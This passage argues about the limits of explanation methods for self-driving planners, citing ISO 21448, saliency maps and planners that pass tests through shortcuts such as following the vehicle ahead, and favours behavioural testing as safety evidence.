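Her argument is strong against a simple explanation that claims to describe everything a network does, but weaker against narrow claims. Engineers don't need to reproduce all of a planner's calculations to establish that removing a pedestrian made it speed up. Interpretable alternatives also need testing. CW-Net, for example, helped people predict a car's behaviour, but its concept scores may carry information that their names don't suggest.

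A safety engineer might also object to explanations because pedestrians are harmed by what a car does, whatever the cause. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a standard for hazards caused by a system's limitations, requires quantitative acceptance criteria or validation targets for each hazard. Unlike a test, a saliency map can't show how often a car failed to stop. Closed-loop driving also revealed the inertia problem without any explanation method.

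Good behaviour in tests can also be misleading. Planners scored well on nuScenes without using their cameras, and a car that stops only because the vehicle ahead stops will pass every pedestrian test in which the vehicle ahead stops. Engineers who suspect this from an explanation can test the car with a pedestrian and no vehicle ahead. The result is behavioural evidence, so it can go into the safety case even if the explanation turns out to be wrong.
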